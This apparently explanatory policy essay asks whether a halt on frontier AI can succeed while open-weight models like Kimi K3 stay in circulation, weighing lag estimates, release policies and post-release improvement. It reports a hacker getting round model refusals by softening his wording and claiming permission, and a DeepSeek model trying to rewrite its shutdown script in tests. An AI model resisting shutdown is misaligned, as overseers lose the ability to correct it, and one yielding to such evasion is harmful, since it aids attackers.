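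This example doesn't support blaming open weights in particular, because the hacker used closed models. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one of his requests as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got around the refusals by wording his requests less aggressively and insisting that he had permission. Better safeguards on closed models would therefore be of limited help, and a freeze would leave both open and closed models in use. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle, and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. Writing in June, a month before K3, he also said that released models could not yet run completely automated campaigns and mainly made expert users faster.

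A halt on new models is a poor remedy for the hacking that people can already do with released models. It has a similar weakness as a way to protect jobs, since employers could keep automating work with the models they have.

Many supporters of a halt mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, which might escape human control. No released model is close to that. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptical observers rated K3 "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026, which caused trouble but did not take over the world. The first half of premise 2 is therefore false for this harm, and the argument depends on the second half, which is whether someone could cheaply turn K3 into a superintelligence or use it to build one.

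In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", by which they mean limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They doubt that superintelligence is the right way to think about future AI, but write that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation is an appealing policy and "possibly even a necessary one". They still expect it to fail in practice, because the knowledge needed to build powerful AI is widespread, governments can afford to train it, and better methods keep lowering the cost.

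### Using a model and improving it

Scott Alexander worries about superintelligence far more than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he is less worried about released weights than one might expect. In a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan, a decade earlier, to share its work openly. At the time, he and other critics imagined AI as a clever algorithm that could leak, allowing anyone who obtained it to become a frontier lab. They didn't yet know how much computing power training would take. Today, he says, people with an open-weight model can use it "but not improve upon it".

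Taken literally, Alexander's claim is wrong, because Airbnb customises Qwen and criminals remove safeguards from released models. He presumably means that people who download a model cannot turn it into a better general model than the leading companies have. If that is true, premise 2 fails for superintelligence, and released weights are much less of an obstacle to a halt. But whether it is true depends on several factual claims, which he doesn't defend in the footnote.

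The first claim, that a large general improvement still takes a lot of computing power, may well be true, but it excludes only people who lack the chips. Alibaba and the Chinese government both have them, and either could start from K3. A halt would therefore have to restrain both, while a hobbyist with one server would matter much less.

A second claim is that cheaper ways of improving models add little overall. The industry's recent shift towards post-training and using more computation when models run gives some reason to doubt this. However, the leading companies spend heavily on both, so their gains are a poor guide to what someone with a few dozen chips could achieve.

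Alexander also has to assume that nobody will find or publish a method that makes frontier training cheap. Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as the weak point of any policy that relies on keeping models scarce. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they warn that a single breakthrough in cutting training costs could cause instability.

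Finally, the released model must not be able to do AI research itself. If thousands of copies of K3 could together do the work of a good research team, whoever ran them would have some of what a frontier lab has, though they would still need chips for the experiments. This would bring back part of Alexander's 2016 fear that people could steal a whole lab by copying a file.

### Whether a partial halt is worth its cost

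Under premise 3, a halt fails if the harm remains possible at all. Few people judge other policies this way. Speed limits leave fatal crashes possible, but most drivers still think the limits are worthwhile.

Suppose criminals using today's released models cause $20 billion of damage a year, and would cause $100 billion with the models of 2031. A halt that did nothing about the first $20 billion would still prevent $80 billion a year. Or suppose a halt cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5 percent to 2 percent. Two-fifths of the risk would remain, but most people would think the reduction well worth having. These numbers are invented, and the real ones may be less favourable. They show only that supporting premise 3 requires comparing the costs and benefits of a halt, and one successful attack on Taiwan is not enough to make that comparison.

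Biological weapons are a good example of a harm that a cap might limit. Alexander expects AI to make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. Most past bioterrorist attacks killed nobody, so he thinks a doubling would add few deaths but would frighten governments into action. He admits that AI might improve too fast for any attack to happen in between. If released models are near the lower end of that range, a halt would leave a modest increase in danger but prevent a huge one. His numbers are illustrative, and he applies the reasoning to a ban on open weights, but it fits a halt at least as well.

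A halt would have substantial downsides. It would delay whatever medicines and scientific results better models would have produced. The Free Beacon adds that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while under attack. This is a good argument against a rollback, but a freeze takes no existing tools away. Defenders would keep Mythos, which is closed and stronger than the released models of its time. They would give up only future tools, which attackers would also have to do without.

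Kapoor and Narayanan make the more general objection that open-weight models and widespread access to closed ones leave a gap of "at most a few months" between the frontier and what the public can get. They argue that if nonproliferation can delay public access by only that long, governments should focus on resilience, meaning the ability of hospitals, power grids and other systems to withstand attacks and recover. To delay access for longer, governments would have to restrict released models, license new ones and perhaps control what researchers publish.

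The advice about resilience is sensible with or without a halt. But the lag is only a few months because DeepSeek, Moonshot and others keep training new models. If those developers stopped too, the released models could catch up only through what people did with the existing weights. Today's lag is therefore weak evidence of how long a halt could last. Their warning about government power is harder to dismiss. A freeze could leave existing models alone, but it would need authority over new training, and if it covered research, it would involve some of the control over publication that they fear.

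### Five years after a halt

If every frontier developer, in the United States, China and elsewhere, stopped development tomorrow and governments enforced the halt until the end of 2031, existing closed models would stay in service. Copies of K3 would also remain on hard drives and servers around the world.

Without the halt, K3 would soon have been obsolete. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind, the public could have downloaded a model as good as today's best closed models by the summer of 2027. By the end of 2031, it could have had a model only months behind the companies' best, which might by then have been a superintelligence.

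Even if nobody manages to improve K3 much, many more people may be able to run it by 2031. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the cost of renting enough H100s to run K3 would fall from about $72 an hour to $18. Criminals who cannot afford K3 now could afford it then, so hacking might well get worse for a while.

Defenders would also have had five years to prepare for attacks using a model that wasn't improving. A software company could run K3 on its own code and fix the flaws it found before attackers discovered them. Hugging Face already used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself in July, as Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. Banks and large software companies might end up safer than they are today, but schools, small hospitals and local governments probably would not, because they are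 slow to install updates.

Ordinary use of AI would keep growing too. Research and training can take more than half of a major lab's computing costs, according to the magazine Palladium, so a halt could free many chips to serve customers. Workers who feared for their jobs might see little relief. But nobody would have built a superintelligence, and researchers would have had five more years to learn how to control one. Alexander thinks preparing for it could take years. For anyone who wanted that time to prepare, the halt would have succeeded even though copies of K3 survived.

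In a second version, people improve K3 gradually, and by 2031 someone has published a descendant as capable as the best closed model of December 2026. Premise 1 also applies to this descendant, so the level available to the public can rise during a halt but not fall. Misuse would be worse than with the original K3, because no company would be monitoring the new model's users. Even so, the public would have taken five years to get what it would otherwise have had in about six months, so the halt would have slowed progress by a factor of about ten.

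The third version of the argument is the one that should worry supporters of a halt. In it, a government or company takes K3, trains it further in secret on chips that inspectors have missed, and gets well past the best model of 2026. Law-abiding developers have stopped, so the rule-breaker now has the most capable AI in the world. Alexander's reassurance about open weights rested partly on closed models being about six months ahead. If the companies had learned to make their own models safe, those models could reveal a danger before it reached the public. Under a halt, that lead would not grow, and a secret project could erase it. Such a halt might be worse than none, particularly if the cheaters were also careless about safety.

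Everyone in these three futures has the same file on the same day. Whether the halt succeeds or fails depends on several questions of fact:

- How capable will the best released model be on the day the halt begins?
- How much could further training and better scaffolding improve it, and how many chips would that take?
- Could the model do enough AI research to reduce its owner's need for a large laboratory?
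- How quickly would better methods and cheaper chips reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model?
- How large a training project could someone hide from governments that were looking for it?

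## How each new release raises the level a halt must accept

The best model released by the day a halt begins sets the level of AI that the public keeps, and delaying the halt can only raise that level.

Released models have usually trailed the best closed models by some months. If the lag is L and the halt begins at time T, then, roughly:

Level open to the public after a halt at T = level of the best closed models at T − L

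If open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months, a halt on January 1, 2027 would leave the public with a model about as good as the best closed model of July 2026. If governments took another year to agree, the public would have a model about as good as the best closed model of July 2027.

The formula assumes that nobody publishes stronger weights after T. But the owners of the best closed models could release them later, or a thief could post them online. The public would then have the best models that existed at T, without anyone training a new one. Governments that want to keep publicly available models at the lower level therefore also need a rule against publishing stronger weights, and good security at the companies that hold them.

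The level a halt must accept has been rising quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, scores 133. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores almost 152, slightly above the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. The open-weight score therefore rose more than 18 points in 16 months, or a little over one point a month. At that pace, it would rise about 28 points during two years of treaty negotiations, which is roughly the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

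### Measuring the lag

Estimates of L depend on the ability and the test. Epoch has a general index and has also measured hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures hacking ability too.

| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
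| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

For its May 2026 estimate of the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28 and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. This test is generous to open models, and when Epoch instead required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

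Kimi K2.6 scored above GPT-5, from August 2025, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, but the margins are small enough that it might be as good as a newer model. The best closed model in April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.

The October 2025 estimate covers a longer period, from January 2023 onwards, and uses a slightly different method. Its 90 percent interval runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The lag also varied a good deal within that period. Epoch AI rated the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September, so a halt in August 2024 would have left the public with an open model rated as capable as the best closed one.

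AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and in attacks on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as the best closed models of February. In a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected company. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

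The hacking lag was six to ten months in AISI's earlier tests, on models from January to September 2025, so it has narrowed. Epoch's general lag has, if anything, widened. Epoch's estimate for hacking, based on GLM-5.3, falls at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two used different tests, so the difference is little evidence of a trend. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

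Delaying a halt by a few months can make a large practical difference. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A halt in June would have left the public with GLM-5.2, which had not matched them. By October, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed frontier of six or seven months earlier, which puts it close to those two models. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

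Open-weight release also makes an ability cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

People who run models at home are further behind. For K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, many more than the minimum needed to hold its weights. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, people running models at home after a halt at T would have roughly the frontier of T − 12 months, and no cloud company could cut them off.

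### Why the gap may be larger than it looks

Epoch says its index may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers have not seen, than on public ones. Epoch thinks this is probably because the developers of open-weight models work harder to raise their scores on public tests. If so, the released models are less capable in ordinary use than their scores suggest, and a halt would leave the public with somewhat less capable models than the formula implies.

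Leading companies also keep some of their best models private, for safety or commercial reasons. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the main model behind the July intrusion into Hugging Face was one that OpenAI used only for internal research. Unreleased models widen the real gap between closed and open models, but they do not reduce what the public can do with an open model such as K3. A wider gap does matter for defenders, who would have stronger closed models to work with if the companies gave them access.

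### Whether open developers could advance alone

The formula also assumes that every developer stops at T. If only the closed American companies stopped, DeepSeek and Moonshot might keep improving at the same pace, overtake the closed models and continue publishing their own models. Or they might stall because they would have no new closed models to follow.

Distillation is the main reason to expect a stall. Open developers can train their models on a closed model's answers to hard problems, so that the models don't have to learn to solve them through expensive trial and error. The two House committees believe that this practice accounts for part of Chinese developers' progress. Anthropic, which can see the traffic on its own servers, wants "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

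Open developers can also learn from what closed companies have shown to be possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden, so DeepSeek could not simply copy it, but knowing that the approach worked must have made it easier for DeepSeek to decide how to use its chips.

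When Llama 3.1 caught up with the frontier in 2024, it had no clearly better model to learn from. Epoch estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, almost twice its estimate for GPT-4. This suggests that an open developer with enough chips can reach the frontier by itself. It is weaker evidence that Chinese developers could do the same, because they have trouble getting chips. However, DeepSeek does much of its post-training with its own specialist models as teachers, and it could continue that without help from abroad.

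Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and, much more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about eleven times as much. Moonshot may have come so close to GPT-5's performance with so little compute because it distilled from closed models or because its engineers found more efficient methods, and we can't tell which from the compute figures.

The closed companies have never all stopped for long, so nobody has tested what would happen if they did. Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run from November 2026 to January 2027, and OpenAI has said it paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). These pauses are too short to show the effect of a longer stop, and both companies' existing models remain available to distil from.

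In a real halt, too, open developers could go on learning from the closed models, and they would have a good chance of reaching the frontier of T even if they could not get past it. At the recent pace of a little over one point a month, they would close Epoch's gap of 8 points in about seven months, or in a little over a year at half that pace. The stall hypothesis, if true, therefore limits how far open models could go after an American halt, but it does not keep them at T − L.

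A worldwide freeze would have the same gap if it forbade only systems more capable than the best existing one. DeepSeek could then lawfully train and publish a model equal to the best closed model at T. To keep public models at the level of T − L, the rules would have to restrict large training runs, even those not meant to surpass the best existing model.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

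If Moonshot had not published K2.6 in April 2026, the public would still have had GLM-5.1, which Z.ai had published two weeks earlier. GLM-5.1 scores 149.9 on Epoch's index, 1.7 points below K2.6. That gap represents perhaps six weeks of progress, and both scores are uncertain enough that the true difference may be zero. At least seven Chinese developers now publish highly capable models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI. If one of them withholds a model, the level available to the public falls only by that model's lead over the next best.

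Commey has built a mathematical model of whom such restraint delays. In it, a laboratory has a model that is useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds the model, other people must wait for a substitute, which might be a rival's release, a stolen copy or a model distilled from a hosted one. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The capability that immediate release adds to a group after t years, compared with withholding, is:

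Added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which gives average waits for a substitute of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, release adds 39 percent of q for the attackers and 50 percent for the defenders, so withholding can hurt defenders more than the skilled attackers it is meant to stop. But opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model, gain nearly all of q from release.

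Which effect is larger depends on the inputs. Commey compared four policies over 2,048 combinations of them:

- Publishing the weights with safeguards, which users can remove, was best in 43.6 percent.
- Giving selected defenders early access and publishing later was best in 31.3 percent.
- Keeping the model on the laboratory's servers was best in 18.3 percent.
- Publishing with minimal restrictions was best in 6.8 percent.

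Commey chose the input ranges as illustrations, so these figures are not probabilities. Keeping the model on servers came out best in 7.7 percent of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones. The exercise is more useful for identifying what a developer should measure than for deciding what the developer should do.

The lag works somewhat like early access for defenders, as long as the closed companies serve them. AISI describes it as time to prepare before the same hacking ability becomes available without safeguards. In Commey's baseline, defenders with early access take about five months on average to put protection in place. Their chance of finishing before both the public release and attackers finding a substitute is about 50 percent with a four-month lag and about 63 percent with a seven-month lag. In another of Commey's examples, where slow defenders face fast attackers,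 even a year's head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time.

A developer can add to the head start by offering a model as a service before it publishes the weights. Moonshot offered K3 this way for 11 days. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 in 2019 before it published the largest version.

The model is relevant to a halt because λ is a sum over every source of substitutes. Suppose seven developers each independently publish an adequate substitute about once every two years. Someone who needs one then waits about three and a half months on average. If one developer stops, the average wait rises to four months. If all seven stop, new releases provide no substitutes. Real developers are not independent, since they learn from each other's papers and weights, so restraint by a leader like Moonshot or DeepSeek might also slow the rest. Even so, a developer acting alone gives the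 public very little extra time, and the same restraint would achieve far more as part of an agreement.

### DeepSeek's conditions for its strongest models

DeepSeek has now set limits on its own releases. On December 3, 2026, it put out a 12-page policy that reaffirms its commitment to open weights but requires separate approval for publishing a model and for offering it as a service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company will rate each model separately in four areas, rather than by its overall benchmark ranking. The areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The rating depends on how the model compares with others:

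- If it is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish it after an ordinary assessment.
- If it matches or beats that model but falls short of the closed frontier, DeepSeek must check it against a set of "red lines", apply safeguards and get approval from an ethics committee.
- If it reaches the closed frontier, DeepSeek may not publish it unless its internal records show a safety margin below the red lines.

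程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that in the middle case the company prefers safeguards that still work after release and will consider publishing in stages. It will also test the model without the filters that run on its own servers. Those filters can make a large difference. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI reported in November that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the filters and 12 percent with them.

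DeepSeek's policy compares each new model with the best open-weight model, so whenever Moonshot or Alibaba publishes something stronger, DeepSeek can publish anything weaker than that with only an ordinary assessment. The Biden administration's export rule had the same feature. The stricter conditions in DeepSeek's policy apply to models that would raise the public level, particularly those that would bring it to the closed frontier. If DeepSeek follows them and others adopt something similar, L is less likely to shrink to zero as it did in 2024.

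DeepSeek's red lines could act as a fixed ceiling, because how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon does not depend on what DeepSeek's rivals have published. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its safety-margin analyses, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a release broke the rules. 观察者网 also found on December 4 that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, and it gave no reason for the removal.

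观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open release safer. If that worked, and users could not easily restore that ability, the hacking ability of public models would rise more slowly than their general ability. A halt could then start when public models were highly capable in general but less capable of hacking.

### China's position

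Beijing supports open release but has kept the option of stopping it. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", and also to strengthen risk awareness and keep AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads the speech as leaving the balance between these aims undecided, though some commentators took the line about openness as a firm commitment. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that state support had helped Chinese open-weight developers considerably but might not last.

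Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Since it did not stop V4, GLM-5.2 or K3, it evidently thought their benefits outweighed their risks. Open models bring China prestige and business abroad and put pressure on American companies' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, because it already watches domestic networks closely. A serious cyberattack, or proof that a model could help create a new pathogen, might change its mind. Even then, officials could ask for safer training data or stronger refusals before banning open release.

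Webster also points out that trailing the Americans by a few months gives Chinese officials advance warning of dangers. If a new kind of model is dangerous, American companies will probably find out first, and Chinese officials can block the Chinese equivalent before its release. An American halt would remove this warning. Chinese officials might then become more careful about releases near the frontier, or they might not notice a danger until the weights were public.

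Given China's current position, the public level will probably keep rising until a halt begins. Under a joint halt, Beijing could stop new releases if it chose to. The level might also stop rising earlier for commercial reasons, which Webster thinks led Alibaba to keep its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

American companies disagree about how much the lag between open models and the frontier should shrink. Microsoft's July 2026 letter, which OpenAI signed later, defended both open release and distillation. It described distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, and asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate uses with theft. If governments follow this advice, open developers will keep their freedom to publish and one of their cheapest ways to catch up, so a halt would have to start from a level close to the frontier.

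Anthropic replied three days later that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but it warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks, and authoritarian governments with more powerful AI than the United States. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", although he wants safety tests for all powerful models (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). Tests could keep the most dangerous models from becoming public, while a crackdown on distillation would slow followers down without forbidding them to publish.

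Amodei also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published on July 28. As Willison describes it, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate halt, and open developers will keep publishing models while that work goes on. A longer lag between the frontier and open models would offset some of the effect of this delay. If a crackdown on distillation stretched that lag, L, from six months to twelve, a halt at the end of 2027 would leave the public with models at the frontier level of December 2026 instead of June 2027.

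## How much a released model can still be improved

People can still improve released models after a halt begins, even if nobody publishes stronger weights. This is hard to prevent because anyone with a copy of Kimi K3 can work on it in private. How far they could get depends on their methods and how many chips they have.

### What each kind of improvement needs

| Method | What it needs besides the weights | Training computation, as a share of the original pre-training |
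|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | A large body of new text and many chips | From about 10 percent to more than 100 percent |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with results that software can check, and chips to generate attempts | From under 1 percent to a large multiple of that |
| Small fine-tunes | Thousands to millions of good examples | Usually under 1 percent |
| Tools, prompts, scaffolding, repeated attempts | Programmers' time and more computation per answer | None |

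Continued pre-training resumes a model's original training in predicting the next token, usually on text about one subject. It is a form of post-training despite its name, because it comes after the original run. It is the most direct way to give a model new knowledge. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using what it already knows, and it works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

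A small fine-tune can teach a model to follow a format, use a tool or behave in a certain way. It is usually also enough to remove a model's safeguards, which makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests but not much more capable.

The methods in the last row can be expensive for a company with millions of customers, but someone who needs one good answer can run them cheaply. A thousand-token answer from DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, so an H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed could make a hundred attempts in 25 seconds.

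### Compute-equivalent gain

A web browser helps a model answer factual questions, and a program that checks solutions helps it with mathematics. To compare such different improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has three steps:

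1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, and apply the technique to it.
2. Record the improved model's score on a test.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model *without* the technique would need to reach the same score.

Compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much, on that test, as training the model with five times the computation.

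Toolformer is a version of the open-weight model GPT-J that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Pre-training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning its 6 billion parameters on about 262 million tokens took roughly 6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (2.62 × 10⁸) FLOP, or a little under 10¹⁹, which is less than 0.1% of the pre-training compute.

Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. A model without tools would have needed more computation than GPT-3 to match Toolformer, so the gain is more than (3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²), or about 20. On another set of questions the gain was only known to exceed 7, and on translation there was no clear gain, even though one of the tools was a translator.

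Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The training they required typically used less than 1 percent of the computation of the original run, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Some techniques instead used more computation for each answer. For example, generating a hundred solutions and submitting the one that a trained checker rated highest had a gain of more than 26 on school mathematics problems, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation. With LATS, a scaffold that lets a model test its code and try again, GPT-3.5 outscored a plainly prompted GPT-4 on a programming test. The gain was more than 10, for about 80 times the computation per answer.

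There are several reasons not to read the survey as showing that someone could apply five new techniques to K3, each with a gain of 5, and multiply the gains. If that were possible, the result would be equivalent to more than 3,000 times the training computation, and no halt based on counting chips would work.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and instead used results from the papers that introduced the techniques. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their technique does best. The measure also exaggerates when a larger model would barely improve the score, because matching the technique by scaling alone would then take an enormous amount of training compute. One estimate for a mathematics test was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues describe some of these figures as implausible. Asking models to reason step by step had a gain of about 9 on some tests, but the gain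 looked smaller when Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models.

The gains were also narrow. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 when measured by how often people preferred its answers, but no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each additional technique for the same task would add less, though they had too little data to measure this.

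The survey's most important limitation for a halt is that it dates from 2023. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release. DeepSeek, for instance, trains its models to reason at length and use tools, so V4 already includes those gains when someone downloads it. Improving it further would require a new technique, or much more of an old one.

### From DeepSeek V3 to R1

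In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which showed how much one new training technique could improve an existing model. DeepSeek started from V3, which it had pre-trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning, notice mistakes and try other approaches. DeepSeek also fine-tuned it on selected examples, partly to make the reasoning readable.

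In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 39 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, and R1 scored 80 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 59 to 71.5 percent. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, it rose only from 25 to 30 percent.

DeepSeek put the cost of this step at $294,000 in the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. Most of that paid for the use of 512 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under two weeks. Calculated the same way, V3 had cost about $5.6 million, so R1 added roughly 5 percent. Neither figure includes salaries or the experiments that led to the final recipe. A developer who repeats the step today can skip many of those experiments because DeepSeek has published the recipe.

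Comparing R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a month later, gives a rough idea of the compute-equivalent gain. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, but it lacked R1's kind of reasoning training. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation it used. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the earlier GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times as much as V3, so GPT-4.5 probably used well over ten times as much as V3.

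| Test | V3 | R1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39% | 80% | 37% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59% | 71.5% | 71% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 25% | 30% | 62.5% |

On competition mathematics, $294,000 of further training improved V3's score by more than the gap between V3 and the larger GPT-4.5. The gain was about equal to that gap on science questions and very small on factual recall. V3 and GPT-4.5 come from different companies and differ in many ways besides scale, so these comparisons are inexact. Still, they fit Toolformer's results, where the size of the gain also depended heavily on the test.

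DeepSeek also compared two ways of improving a smaller released model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 47 percent on the AIME, while fine-tuning it on R1's answers was easier and brought it to about 73 percent. But Davidson and colleagues point out that fine-tuning of this kind cannot improve the largest existing models, because it requires answers from a better model.

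### Cursor's Composer models

Composer 2, a coding model, is a better test than R1 of what someone else can do with a released model, because R1's developer had made its own base. Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor with built-in AI, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Moonshot's employees found this out by examining the model. Moonshot then publicly congratulated Cursor and said that the company had used K2.5 under an authorised commercial arrangement (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

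The Cursor research team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. In the first, Cursor continued K2.5's pre-training on a large collection of text, mostly code, then briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks. In the second, Cursor trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a close copy of Cursor's editor. Cursor updated all the model's weights, rather than training only a small set of added weights.

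The results below are in percent. Cursor ran most of these tests itself, but the Terminal-Bench score for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 comes from a public leaderboard.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 |

Composer 2 improved most on CursorBench, whose tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers. It improved less on Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, and least on SWE-bench Multilingual, which mainly tests bug fixing. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 percent for K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would put Composer 2's gain at less than a point. Some of the improvement on CursorBench probably came from training Composer 2 with Cursor's tools, which K2.5 had not been trained to use.

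CursorBench has advantages over the public tests, because its tasks are larger, vaguer and less likely to be in other companies' training data. But it is also the test Cursor has the most reason to do well on, and outsiders can check it the least. The company later admitted that it had accidentally included an old copy of its own code in the training data for another model, Grok 4.5, which gave that model an advantage on CursorBench.

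Composer 2.5, built on the same K2.5 weights, followed later in the spring. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports a score of 63.2 percent on a harder version of CursorBench, up from 52.2 for Composer 2. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, at their best settings, scored 64.8 and 64.3. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored about 69 percent, far below GPT-5.5's 82.7.

Independent testing supports the claim that Composer 2.5 was close to the frontier in programming. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that it came third on a coding index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On another version of Cursor's own test, Composer 2.5 scored 56.1 percent, ahead of Moonshot's later coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, at 49.7 percent.

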